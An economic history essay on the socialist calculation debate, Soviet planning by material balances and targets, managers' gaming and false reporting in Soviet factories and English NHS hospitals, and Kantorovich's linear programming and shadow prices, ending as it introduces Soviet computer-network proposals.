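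Hayek's claim that there are too many data to collect and too many equations to solve is partly about computing power, and that part is weaker now that computers solve systems far larger than the one he described. Lange made this reply in a 1967 essay about computers. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, also consider the old question settled in the planners' favour. They add that the debate assumed a board that already knew every resource, every production technique and society's priorities, and whose instructions everyone obeyed.

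Hayek also claimed that some knowledge cannot go into the reports that planners receive, mainly because statisticians have to lump things together. A table might list 500 lorries, but a haulier needs to know that one of them is in the next village with a flat tyre. Faster calculation alone would not help, because the missing detail never reaches the computer. More detailed records would help, and planners can now record a ship's empty hold fairly easily. A foreman's sense that a loom sounds wrong is harder to record. He would have to realise that it mattered, put it into words and have some reason to report it. A manager who expects a harder target next year also has a reason to withhold information.

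Computing power does least to answer the claim that some knowledge does not exist until people compete and try things. Hayek made this point more clearly in 1935 than in 1945. He argued that much of what engineers contribute is "a technique of thought" for finding new solutions when circumstances change. A third way to make the blankets might use only 2 tons of coal, but no one can report it to the board until somebody looks for it. A computer could help with the search and might even come up with the method, but somebody would still have to build and run the mill to find out what the blankets really cost.

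This claim is close to what Barone had said about experiments, which he thought his ministry could run. The claim is therefore a strong objection to a plan that fixes every method in advance, but a much weaker one to public ownership. Hayek accepted in 1935 that competition among independent state-owned firms would avoid most objections to central planning. He doubted that such a system still deserved to be called planning, and the system left open whether managers would behave sensibly with capital they did not own.

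### What prices leave out

Hayek was comparing planning with markets, so the faults of markets also bear on his argument. He expected a planned economy to produce less than a market would in similar circumstances, because it would put resources in the wrong places, but he did not predict that it would stop working. He wrote that a splendid new tractor factory could be a waste if the tractors cost more than the labour they replaced.

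Market prices can also misdirect resources. When the mill buys coal at 70 crowns a ton, it pays the mine but not the neighbours who breathe the smoke. If the smoke from each ton does 20 crowns' worth of harm, the mill is choosing its method using a price that is 20 crowns too low. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxes to correct such errors in 1920, the same year as Mises's essay. A tax of 20 crowns a ton would let the mill go on making its own decisions, but an official would have to estimate the harm, which is a small version of the planner's problem. Mises knew that prices were incomplete. He wrote that the accounts of a waterworks would leave out the beauty of the waterfall it spoiled, except where they showed a loss of tourists. He thought people could weigh the beauty against the money for themselves, which is more or less how Neurath wanted them to choose between whole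 plans.

Prices also give more weight to people with more money. In a cold winter, a rich family can outbid a poor one for blankets, even if it already has plenty and the poor family has none. Hayek described prices as signals of how urgently people want things, but they show only how much people will pay. This is a good objection to how income is distributed, but a weaker objection to using prices. Lange's socialists would have kept prices and made incomes more equal, and a capitalist government can also reduce inequality to some extent through taxes and benefits.

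Large firms are harder for opponents of planning to explain. In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase pointed out that a worker who moves to another department usually does so because a manager has ordered it, not because prices have changed. He argued that firms plan internally because finding prices and negotiating contracts also have costs. If planning always wasted resources, big companies would lose out to networks of small traders.

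Mises had anticipated part of this. He agreed that the departments of a large company can keep separate accounts and compare their results, but said this works only because markets outside the company have priced the labour and materials they use. A company that owns both a mine and a mill can look up what other buyers would pay for its coal. If the company owned everything in the country, there would be no other buyers. The success of large firms is therefore good evidence that planning can work on a large scale with market prices to guide it, but poor evidence that planning could replace those prices.

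### Who chooses the planner's ends

Nearly all of this debate concerns how to reach ends already chosen. Barone's ministry begins with a formula for sharing out the income from public property, which the community has chosen on "ethical and social criteria" that he does not discuss. A different formula would change who has money, what people buy and therefore which plan is best. His definition of the best plan is also a choice. Barone showed that the ministry could not find a plan so good that any change would make everybody worse off, so he settled for one where the total losses from any change would exceed the total gains. Some people may do badly under that plan, just as some may live far from an ambulance when a planner minimises the average distance.

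Hayek's early argument applies equally to a planner who ignores what people want. In 1935 he wrote that a dictator who personally ranks everyone's needs escapes "the impossible task" of combining their preferences into one scale, but still has to work out how to use land, labour and machines to meet those needs. If a computer solved that problem, it could be as useful to the dictator as to a parliament.

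Lange's board would decide how much to invest and which public goods to supply, so it would also decide how much people should give up now for later generations. Neurath's choice about coal was of this kind, and he at least wanted people to make it openly. Mises considered the planning body's structure and how it would represent the communal will "of subsidiary importance" to his argument.

Hayek took up the question in 1944 in a popular book, *The Road to Serfdom*. He thought that a parliament might agree to have an economic plan and then fail to agree on its contents. He warned that voters would lose patience with the deadlock and ask for experts or a single leader with the power to decide.

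## Governing by targets: Soviet factories and, later, English hospitals

Lenin's government founded Gosplan, the Soviet state planning commission, in February 1921, about a year after Mises published his case against planning. It had little to plan at first, because Lenin was about to let private trade back into the economy. Harrison (2004), in *Gosplan*, describes a long argument over what the agency was for. Some economists wanted it to share out scarce resources much as a market would, but without booms and slumps. Others wanted the plan to force resources into the government's priorities and leave everyone else to divide the remainder. The second group won. Stalin began to close down the mixed economy in 1928, and in April 1929 a party conference approved the first five-year plan. It called for national income to double, the output of investment goods to triple, and consumption per head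 to rise by two-thirds.

### Balancing coal and steel

Gosplan's main tool was the material balance, a table for each important good that set its sources against its uses:

production + stocks + imports = use by industry + use by households + exports

Linz's *Material Balances* divides yearly planning into three stages. Gosplan sent provisional targets down through the ministries to the factories. The factories replied with lists of the materials they would need. Gosplan then adjusted the quantities until both sides of every table matched.

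The last stage was difficult because the tables depended on each other. Suppose the leadership wants 100 tons of steel for new machines and 100 tons of coal for household stoves. Making a ton of steel takes 2 tons of coal, and mining a ton of coal uses 0.1 tons of steel in rails and props. The 100 tons of steel need 200 tons of coal, so the mines must produce 300. Mining 300 tons uses 30 tons of steel, so the steelworks must produce 130, which raises the mines' target to 360. The next round gives 136 tons of steel and 372 of coal, and the figures eventually settle at 137.5 and 375.

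A clerk could work through this example by hand in a morning, but Gosplan had to balance thousands of goods, and Soviet mathematicians only later looked for ways to solve all the tables at once. If the planners stopped calculating early, at 130 tons of steel and 300 of coal, the steelworks would burn 260 tons of coal and leave households 40 instead of 100. The price of coal would not rise. Instead, planners supplied high-priority industries first, and consumers usually went without.

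Soviet planning was less orderly in practice. Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, used government files from the 1930s to work out how factories got their plans. The Politburo, the party's top committee, set the investment budget and a few broad totals. Gosplan, which had about 700 specialists in the mid-1930s, bargained with the ministries, the ministries with their branch administrations, and the branch administrations with the factories. The bargaining started in the summer and usually ran well past New Year. By mid-September 1938, the branches of heavy industry had approved only 71.5 per cent of their factories' plans for that year. In the meantime, factories worked from provisional figures, which almost any superior could change. In 1946 the minister for the aviation industry complained that it would be better to have one plan than to change it twenty times.

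The planners also lacked good figures for how much material each product needed. The head of supply at the ministry of heavy industry said he would give one branch 100 units and another 90, then reverse the amounts the next quarter and see what happened. "We do this on the basis of feel," he said. Lange had also proposed trial and error, but his planning board would have watched for shortages and surpluses at a stated price. The supply chief had only complaints from the factories, which had good reason to complain whatever they got.

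The Soviet Union is a weak test of whether a central optimizer can run an economy, because nobody there did much optimizing. It is a better test of how people behave when their superiors judge them by numbers.

### Steel, tanks and famine

Soviet leaders got much of what they wanted. According to Harrison's *Foundations of the Soviet Command Economy, 1917 to 1941* (2016), Lenin and Stalin aimed to overtake the advanced countries in total production and military power, and cared much less about individual well-being. Output per head rose by 50 per cent between 1913 and 1940, despite a civil war that wrecked the economy, while the world average rose by a third. Industry, transport and services grew from a quarter of the economy to three-fifths, mostly between 1928 and 1932. No market economy has changed so quickly in peacetime. During the Second World War, with the help of American and British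 supplies, Soviet factories built more tanks and aircraft than Germany's did, even after the invasion of 1941 had cost the country much of its industrial west.

The population suffered for this. Household consumption fell from four-fifths of national spending to just over half, so people consumed little more in 1940 than they had under the tsar. A famine between 1932 and 1934 killed millions. The state sent millions more to labour camps and penal colonies, where it worked some of them to death. But those who survived generally lived longer than their parents had. Life expectancy at birth rose from about 30 years in 1897 to more than 40 by 1940.

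It is hard to say how much of the growth came from planning, because a government willing to hold down consumption by force can build a lot of steelworks even with a fairly crude plan. The economy grew little during the upheaval of the first five-year plan, and four-fifths of the rise in national income between 1913 and 1940 came in the four years from 1934 to 1937.

Missing information does not fully explain the famine either. The security police regularly reported on the mood of workers in the big factories and government offices, and Stalin responded to signs of discontent by sending them more supplies. Harrison writes that nobody responded to the discontent of collective farmers. The regime could find out who was hungry when it wanted to, and it cared much less about some people's hunger than others'.

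### Nails by the ton

The economist Joseph Berliner interviewed Soviet emigrants in the 1950s about how factories really worked. According to his figures, cited in *Forging Success* (Harrison 2009), a factory director who missed the monthly target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and in some cases much more. Repeated failure could permanently damage a director's career.

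The safest response was to get an easy target. Managers understated to planners what their factories could produce and asked for more materials than they needed. One head of the ministry of heavy industry was dismayed to discover that his factories had met their production plans for years while receiving only 40 to 50 per cent of the supplies they had requested. Managers also hid reserves. A textile factory near Vladimir kept machines that were not in its plan, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan grew part of its crop on undeclared land, which made its yields look better. Hoarding wasted resources, but it was sensible for managers whose deliveries often failed to arrive.

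Managers could also exploit the unit of measurement. For example, a factory's machines might make 1,000 nails an hour, whatever the size, with large nails weighing 50 grams and small ones 2 grams. A target of 10 tons would take 200 hours to meet with large nails and 5,000 hours with small ones. A target of a million nails would take 50 tons of steel with large nails but only 2 tons with small ones, so a manager short of steel would make small nails. Builders need both sizes, but neither target gives the factory a reason to make both.

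The best-known illustration of this is a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, which showed a director who had met the month's plan with one gigantic nail. No factory is known to have made such a nail, but the cartoon exaggerated a real problem. Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, complained in 1959 that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners counted them by the ton. Planners had also tried other units, and by the 1940s most industrial targets were in roubles at fixed prices. This let a factory mix its products but rewarded it for favouring those with a high price relative to the effort of making them.

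Quality suffered most at the end of a planning period, when managers rushed to finish. Builders in the city of Chelyabinsk completed more than half of the 1960 housing plan in December. In the last days of the year, local leaders accepted 36 blocks of flats as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water or heating, and some had no roofs. The city had done the same in the two previous years. Repairing the flats added in 1958 cost 16 million roubles.

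Some managers lied about their output. In August 1943 a Chelyabinsk tank factory reported that it had met its monthly plan, but it did not finish August's tanks until 15 September. That left it behind for September, so its managers lied again, with the regional party's encouragement. The scheme seems to have failed because the factory won third prize in a national competition, and workers who knew the truth began to grumble.

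Harrison studied 59 trials for false reporting from 1946 and 1947, and 88 cases between 1943 and 1962 that Communist Party investigators considered proven. The average fraud covered about a quarter of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party cases. Those figures probably overstate the typical fraud, since officials tended to pick out serious cases. Emigrants told interviewers that small falsifications were everywhere but large ones were rare.

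Stalin's government could punish false reporting severely. A secret decree in July 1946 led to a burst of prosecutions, in which courts convicted 242 of 249 defendants over four months. The campaign as a whole produced four death sentences. But it faded within a year, and in normal times four out of five of the party's cases ended in a transfer to another job or something milder. The officials who should have caught a lying manager often had their own targets, which depended on the same figures. Customers also kept quiet, because they might need a favour from their supplier later.

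### What an extra ton is worth

The economist Alec Nove wrote in 1958 that a wise Soviet director would fulfil 105 per cent of the plan but never 125 per cent. Gosplan usually planned "from the achieved level", taking the last period's results and adding something for growth, so a factory that did unusually well could expect a harder target next time. Managers therefore held output back, and economists call this the ratchet effect.

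Martin Weitzman modelled the problem mathematically in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980). In a simple version, the manager earns a bonus *b* for each ton above the target and loses *b* for each ton below it. Next year's target rises by a fraction λ of this year's overfulfilment. The manager discounts future income at a rate *r* per year, so a rouble next year is worth 1/(1 + *r*) roubles today.

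Suppose the manager produces one extra ton this year and then goes back to normal. The extra ton earns *b*. Next year's target is λ tons higher than it would have been, which costs λ*b*. Because the manager beats that higher target by less, the following year's target is higher by only λ(1 − λ), and the effect keeps shrinking by the same proportion. The discounted cost of all the higher targets is

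λ*b*/(1 + *r*) + λ(1 − λ)*b*/(1 + *r*)² + λ(1 − λ)²*b*/(1 + *r*)³ + … = λ*b*/(λ + *r*)

Subtracting this from *b* gives the true value of the extra ton to the manager:

*b* − λ*b*/(λ + *r*) = *b*/(1 + λ/*r*)

If λ is 0.4 and *r* is 0.1, the extra ton is worth *b*/5. With a bonus of 100 roubles a ton, the manager's accounts look like this:

| | Change in bonus (roubles) | Value today (roubles) |
|---|---|---|
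| This year | +100 | +100 |
| Next year | −40 | −36.4 |
| Year after | −24 | −19.8 |
| Third year | −14.4 | −10.8 |
| All later years | −21.6 | −13.0 |
| Total | 0 | +20 |

Four-fifths of the incentive is gone, and the manager gains only because the bonus arrives before the harder targets. More frequent planning weakens the incentive further. If Gosplan revises the target by the same fraction every quarter, and the manager discounts at 2.5 per cent a quarter, the extra ton is worth only *b*/17. In practice, Soviet factories worked to quarterly plans.

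A manager who expects to leave soon cares less about future targets, which has the same effect as a higher *r*. At a rate of 0.5, the extra ton is worth more than half of *b*. Rotating managers would therefore weaken the ratchet, but it would also help those who lied about their output and hoped to leave before anyone noticed.

The planners could have avoided the ratchet by promising never to raise a target because of good results, but past output was one of their few guides to a factory's real capacity, and managers would have had to believe the promise. The false reports in Harrison's files fit the theory, since even managers who invented their results were careful not to claim too much. In the 16 cases that give a figure, no manager claimed less than 100 per cent of the plan, and half claimed 100.9 per cent or less.

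Targets do not always produce a ratchet. In an experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), workers held back output when they had no alternative employer, but almost stopped when there was competition in the labour market. A Soviet manager could change factories but could not leave the state's employment. The effect is also hard to measure. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that the tests in earlier research can detect a ratchet where none exists.

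### Meat for Khrushchev

In December 1958 Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965. National meat deliveries would have to rise from 8 million tons a year to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the ambitious party chief of Ryazan, a rural province south-east of Moscow, promised enormous increases. Khrushchev praised him in public, and other provinces made similar promises.

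The first results looked astonishing because farms slaughtered much of their livestock, including horses, and officials counted future deliveries as already made. Officials also counted the same meat more than once as it circulated between provinces. Farms lost money each time, because they typically bought food back from the state at the retail price and resold it at the much lower official purchase price. By October 1960 Ryazan's collective farms had 2.6 million roubles in the bank and debts of 350 million, and many could no longer pay their workers.

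One province could buy meat from its neighbours, but not once they were trying to do the same. The promised meat never reached the shops, and the scandal became public in January 1961. Larionov shot himself. The government introduced prison sentences of up to three years for false accounting, and Khrushchev's colleagues still held the affair against him when they removed him in 1964.

Harrison argues that more honesty in Ryazan might have done more harm. Larionov could have delivered more real meat only by slaughtering more animals, which would have left even less to eat in later years. If Harrison is right, the lies partly protected the country from a terrible target, but they also delayed the moment when Khrushchev had to admit it was terrible.

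Dictatorship may explain what happened in Ryazan, and perhaps also the hidden machines and the unfinished flats. Larionov could not safely tell Khrushchev that the plan was absurd, newspapers printed what the party wanted, and hungry customers could not vote anyone out. England later ran its hospitals by targets too, but it had elections and a free press, so its case helps separate the effects of targets from those of dictatorship.

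### Stars for hospitals

Tony Blair's government used targets to try to cut the long waits that had troubled Britain's National Health Service (NHS) for decades. From 2001 the Department of Health in England gave each NHS trust, the local body that runs a hospital or an ambulance service, an annual rating of zero to three stars. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target, but a few key ones, mostly about waiting, counted most. The department published the results, and managers with poor ratings risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning.

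The reported improvements were large:

- In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in hospital accident and emergency departments. Between April and June 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, although more people were using them.
- Ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. The government made this a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent.

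For years, the ambulance target had little effect on the worst services. They improved when managers' reputations and jobs began to depend on meeting it.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also measured their hospitals' performance but, unlike England, did not publish ratings to shame them or tie rewards and penalties to the results. According to official figures, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission by the end of March 2003. The share of patients on the waiting list who had waited that long was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, and waits in those countries had not generally improved since 2000. Spending is unlikely to explain the difference, because all three spent more per person on health than England did. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research,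 had "no doubt" that targets and terror worked in England by making managers concentrate on waiting times.

### Seven minutes and fifty-nine seconds

English managers did many of the same things as Soviet managers. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some of their response times. A graph of honestly recorded times should be fairly smooth around the eight-minute target, but the graphs that revealed the corrections had a spike just before eight minutes and a gap just after. Services also had some freedom to decide which calls the target covered, and the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Some trusts allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more people in time, and left rural patients to wait longer.

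English hospitals also gamed their targets. Some drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. Some kept patients outside in ambulances until the emergency department could be sure of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. Another target set a 12-hour limit on how long emergency patients could wait on a trolley for a bed, so staff put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

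The worst documented harm came from neglecting care that the targets did not measure. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The managers did not have to falsify anything to improve the figure they were accountable for. They neglected patients it did not cover, much as a nail factory with a target in tons would neglect small nails.

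Using documents and interviews with senior officials, Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, found all three classic Soviet forms of gaming under the Blair government's targets: distorted output, the ratchet and the threshold effect, where people who could do better than the target have no reason to. Ambulance services, for example, tended to reach their 75 per cent target and stop improving. A government can reduce the threshold effect by asking more of the best performers, but this strengthens the ratchet. Setting everyone the same target avoids the ratchet but lets the best performers relax.

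Dictatorship did not cause gaming, but it probably affected how long gaming went on and how much harm it did. In England, auditors, inspectors, doctors and a parliamentary committee exposed gaming within a few years. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Blair on television that some family doctors' surgeries were refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead because they had a target to see patients within 48 hours. Blair seemed not to know. Soviet citizens had fewer chances to embarrass a leader in this way, and the Soviet target system lasted about 60 years.

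Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the English improvement was real, because nobody had checked the data systematically. Patient surveys offer some evidence from outside the hospitals. In 2004–05 the official figures showed 96 per cent of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said that they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the survey figure had risen from 69 per cent two years earlier, which suggests that waits did get shorter, though by less than the government believed. The surveys cannot show whether care got worse in ways that neither they nor the official figures measured. A separate study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care.

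### Checking the numbers

Several organisations already inspected the NHS, but much of the data behind the ratings came from the trusts themselves. The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood recommended regular audits by a body with the power to ask awkward questions. They suspected that ministers preferred not to look too closely, since the reported successes were also the government's. Soviet supervisors had a similar reason not to look closely, because their factories' reported successes also counted as their own.

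Stalin had seen that he needed an honest source of figures, so he did not judge Gosplan's staff by how well the economy did or whether factories met the plan. This gave them less reason than the ministries to lie to him. But he purged the agency three times to keep it loyal, and it stayed out of the detailed management of factories, where most of the gaming took place. An auditor needs to be independent of the people who want good news and close enough to see what is happening.

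The second proposal was to make measurement less predictable. Drivers may know where a speed camera is without knowing whether it is switched on. In the same way, a government could publish its general standards without revealing exactly what it would measure or when. A hospital that does not know which week will be measured cannot cancel operations just for that week. Bevan and Hood thought this was compatible with openness if the government published the rules for choosing measures in advance and the details afterwards. But managers will find it harder to accept or learn from a bad rating if they could not have known what they were supposed to achieve. And the ambulance services improved partly because they knew precisely what the government wanted.

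Inspectors could also visit and talk to people. In American and Australian nursing homes, staff give inspectors a useful tip during nearly every inspection. At a children's heart surgery unit in Bristol, where far too many patients died in the 1990s, staff were distressed by what was happening. An inspector who visited might have learned this sooner than someone studying the statistics. Bevan and Hood wanted such visits to be random and to supplement the figures.

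The government published its last star ratings in July 2005 (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). The system that followed relied more on hospitals' self-assessments and less on visits. A commission with no staff based in the hospitals became responsible for auditing their data.

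## Soviet mathematical planning and the OGAS network, 1939 to 1985

In the 1930s, while Soviet supply officials were allocating materials largely by intuition, the Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to calculate the best allocation. The Plywood Trust asked him how to divide the time of eight peeling machines among five kinds of wood to produce the most peeled wood. Each machine was better at some kinds than others, and the trust needed the five kinds in fixed proportions.

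Kantorovich's 1939 booklet, translated as *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960), explains that ordinary calculus was no help because it would have meant solving "tens of thousands or even millions of systems of equations". He found a much shorter method. His work was the first in linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan when everything is proportional, so that twice the machine time gives twice the output. In 1947 the American mathematician George Dantzig created the first method that could solve any such problem.

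### Tops and frames

A workshop makes tables, and each table needs one top and one frame. In an hour, machine A can make 6 tops or 3 frames, and machine B can make 4 tops or 4 frames. If each machine makes complete tables by itself, A spends 20 minutes on tops and 40 on frames, which gives 2 tables. B divides its hour evenly and also makes 2, so the workshop gets 4 tables an hour.

It can do better, because A gives up only half a frame for each top it makes, while B gives up a whole one. A should therefore concentrate on tops and B on frames. But if they did nothing else they would make 6 tops and only 4 frames, so A has to spend some time on frames too. If A spends a fraction *t* of the hour on tops, the numbers of tops and frames match when

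6*t* = 4 + 3(1 − *t*)

This gives *t* = 7/9. A makes tops for about 47 minutes and frames for the other 13, and the workshop produces 4.67 tables an hour, a sixth more than before. In Kantorovich's own teaching example, dividing the work better among seven machines raised output from 77 sets of parts a day to 86, and he pointed out that the increase cost nothing.

Suppose the workshop gets one spare top. A can then move some of its time from tops to frames, which raises that hour's output from 4.67 tables to 5. A spare frame would raise it to 5.33. These gains, 1/3 of a table for a top and 2/3 for a frame, are the parts' shadow prices. A shadow price is how much the best achievable result would improve with one more unit of something scarce.

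Two equations give the same prices. If a top is worth *p* tables and a frame *q*, the two parts are together worth one table, so *p* + *q* = 1. A works on both parts, which makes sense only if an hour on either produces the same value, so 6*p* = 3*q*. The solution is *p* = 1/3 and *q* = 2/3.

Kantorovich usually found the prices by guessing and correcting. The workshop could make at most 10 tops or 7 frames an hour, so a reasonable first guess is 7 for a top and 10 for a frame, since frames are harder to make. At those prices A earns more from tops and B earns more from frames, so the workshop makes too few frames. The planner then raises the price of a frame until A would earn as much from frames as from tops, which happens at 14, twice the price of a top. Lange wanted his planning board to correct prices in much the same way, but Kantorovich could do it on paper before production began.

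Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, calls the link between plans and prices Kantorovich's fundamental economic insight. Every optimal plan of this kind implies a set of prices, even if the planners wrote it entirely in quantities, while a wasteful plan, such as the workshop's first, implies none. In that plan, A made complete tables by itself, and splitting its hour between frames and tops made sense only if a frame was worth two tops. Splitting B's hour made sense only if a frame was worth one top, so no single price could justify both.

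This partly answers Mises, who had thought that planners without markets would have no common unit for comparing methods of production. Kantorovich's planner has one, which in the workshop is the table. But the prices depend on the planner's objective as well as on the machines. If the workshop switches to tables with a shelf underneath, each needs two tops and one frame. A now makes only tops, while B spends ten minutes of each hour on tops and the rest on frames. Because B does both jobs and makes 4 of either in an hour, a frame is now worth one top. That is half its earlier relative price, although only the planner's objective has changed.

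### "Objectively determined valuations"

Kantorovich wanted to apply his method to the whole Soviet economy, and by 1942 he had written a book explaining how. Gosplan condemned it at a meeting the following year. Uchoa and Sadykov (2024), in *Kantorovich and Zalgaller (1951)*, report that some objections were practical, since the method would have required an enormous amount of arithmetic by hand. The main objections were ideological. Marxists held that the value of a good came entirely from the labour in it, while Kantorovich's calculations treated labour as one scarce resource among many and gave prices to the others too. One speaker said that "the fascist Pareto", a favourite of Mussolini, had already proposed an optimum. Officials privately discussed whether to arrest Kantorovich. He gave up economics and later described a long depression.

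Kantorovich and his colleagues also changed their vocabulary. He first called his prices "resolving multipliers". In a 1951 book on cutting metal they became "indices", and when he finally published his 1942 manuscript in 1959 they were "objectively determined valuations". In *L. V. Kantorovich and linear programming* (2007), his former student Anatoly Vershik welcomed the word "objectively" because Marxists were "defenseless against the term". The word was also a little misleading because, as the table with a shelf shows, the valuations depend on a goal that someone has to choose first.

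The economist Aron Katsenelinboigen, who spent about fifteen years in the Soviet field before writing *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* (1986), thought ideology was no serious obstacle, because Soviet leaders could find a quotation from Marx or Lenin to justify almost anything that strengthened their power. He was mostly describing the years after Stalin died in 1953, when a wrong theory had become much less dangerous. The talk of arrest is good evidence that the danger was real in the 1940s.

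### The carriage works and its scrap

Kantorovich's methods stayed in use for particular jobs. In 1948 and 1949 his colleague Viktor Zalgaller applied them at the Egorov railway-carriage works in Leningrad, which cut large amounts of sheet metal and threw much of it away as offcuts. One of the cutting problems involved 71 different rectangles.

The sources don't fully match the popular story that this factory cut its metal so well that it missed its target for handing over scrap. In Gardner's version, taken from an article Katsenelinboigen wrote in the late 1970s, the new method halved the scrap and left steel plants in the region short of it. The Leningrad party then summoned Kantorovich for allegedly sabotaging the economy, and the military rescued him because it needed him for the atomic programme. Vershik remembered only that proposals for better cutting had clashed with bonuses for people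 who collected more waste for recycling, and he did not say where.

Neither man mentions a scrap target that the carriage works missed. The cutting project is well documented. In his preface to the 1951 book, translated by Uchoa and Sadykov, Kantorovich thanked the factory's foremen and workers and mentioned no trouble, though a Soviet author would hardly have mentioned a party summons there. There probably was a conflict between saving metal and somebody's need for scrap, since two people who knew him described one independently. The summons is known from only one account, published about thirty years later, and the missed target looks like an embellishment.

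If the steel plants did run short of scrap, the planners could have fixed the problem by adjusting two numbers. A carriage works that wastes less sheet metal also orders less of it, so the steel plants lose some scrap but have less sheet to make, and the country saves the fuel it would have used to melt and roll the same metal again. A steel plant whose output target stayed the same would have less scrap but just as much steel to make.

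### A plan made of prices

After 1956 Kantorovich could teach his methods openly. Vershik recalls that the authorities tested Kantorovich in about 1959 by giving a team of 15 to 20 mathematicians a week to recommend new taxi fares. Their proposals included an initial charge for getting into the cab. The government adopted the recommendations in 1961, and the team's predictions of how passengers would respond proved accurate.

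Other economists wanted to go much further. In 1963 the Academy of Sciences opened the Central Economic-Mathematical Institute in Moscow under Nikolai Fedorenko, and its staff developed a proposal called the System of Optimal Functioning of the Economy, or SOFE. According to *The Growth and Marcescence of SOFE* (Ericson, 2018), a national computer system would collect information from enterprises, and planners would calculate a plan in several rounds, exchanging figures with the levels below. Moscow would then give each enterprise a few stable targets and a set of shadow prices, instead of a long list of changeable orders. Enterprises would bid for state orders, sign contracts with one another, and borrow money for investment instead of receiving grants. The state would still own everything and decide each factory's line of business.

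The proposal relied on shadow prices to let people make good decisions locally. In July 2026 the computer scientist David McAllester revisited the mathematics behind this idea in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, which is about a hypothetical economy with no human workers or managers. His central theorem is that a plan is optimal, in the sense that no small change would improve it, exactly when there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit.

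The workshop satisfies this test. An hour of machine A is worth 2 tables, and an hour of B is worth 8/3. B breaks even by making frames, because 4 × 2/3 = 8/3. It would earn only 4/3 by making tops, so a profit-seeking operator would not make them, even without having seen the plan.

Kantorovich's theorem implies that central optimization and local profit-seeking agree on the best plan. McAllester's summary that the two are "essentially equivalent" is close to this, but McAllester also credits Kantorovich with showing that the most efficient production comes from a free market of competing agents, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The theorem does not establish whether a planner or a market would find the best plan faster or adapt better when a machine breaks down. Prices alone also may not be enough to carry out the plan. Machine A earns the same from tops and frames,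 so somebody still has to tell its operator to spend 47 minutes on one and 13 on the other.

### Whose objective?

McAllester's imagined economy maximises consumption, with each good weighted by its market price, so people in effect vote with their purchases. McAllester concedes that the rich get more votes and suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, but then sets fairness aside to do the mathematics.

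Soviet economists could not set aside the question of what the whole country should maximise, because the shadow prices they wanted to send to every factory depended on the answer. They argued about it through the late 1960s, and Ericson distinguishes three answers.

Kantorovich and Katsenelinboigen would have let the political leadership set the targets or proportions for output, then had planners produce as much as possible on those terms. This is the plywood problem on a national scale. The leaders might decide that one "set" of national output contains a flat, twenty pairs of shoes and a thousandth of a tank, and the computer would find the plan that makes the most sets. This is the simplest approach mathematically, but it reduces the entire political question to what the set contains. If the leaders wanted more tanks, the shadow price of steel would rise and every enterprise would economise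 on steel, without anyone having had to justify the extra tanks.

Vasily Nemchinov, the economist who had set up the country's first laboratory for mathematical economics, preferred to build the objective from "rational, scientifically based norms". Experts can say roughly how much protein a child needs, but they have much more difficulty saying whether a family with enough protein would rather have a bigger kitchen or a summer holiday. Another economist, Volkonskii, proposed using demand to learn what users wanted, with feedback resembling a market's. Planners could have learned about kitchens and holidays this way, but not about tanks or clean rivers, which shoppers do not buy.

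Any of the three could have improved on a plan that left flats without roofs. But somebody needed the authority to choose between them, and in the Soviet Union that was the party leadership. Katsenelinboigen thought this explained why the leaders liked mathematical methods. Markets would have threatened their power to appoint people and the privileges that went with it, whereas with computers it seemed they could improve the economy and stay in charge. Critics in the 1960s called the project a "technocratic utopia" and an attempt to build a golden cage. Katsenelinboigen partly agreed. He wrote that economic success depends on being able to limit what leaders want, because their intentions may not be good, and no objective function written for those leaders could do that.

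Gosplan rejected SOFE's plans for a different reason. Its officials said the plans were at best forecasts, whereas a real plan was an order. They used computers to process information, but considered mathematical results only in preliminary discussions. For a long-term plan covering 1976 to 1990, Gosplan built a model of 18 sectors and broke it down into 260 products, but never used the results in an actual plan.

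Gosplan was defending its own position, but it had reason to distrust the calculations. The official tables covered only about 60 per cent of the output of many critical goods, because so many ministries produced them. The system contained more than 400 million norms for how much material each job should use, and planners deliberately set many too low to put pressure on factories. Ericson concludes that the resulting models gave precise solutions to the wrong problem. Smaller applications went better. For example, economists worked out the best locations for cement plants in Central Asia.

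### Glushkov's network

SOFE needed a computer network to supply its data, and several people had already proposed one. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, suggested linking computers at large factories and government agencies into a single system for managing the economy. According to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*, the authorities rejected one of his proposals outright, expelled him from the party and discharged him from the army.

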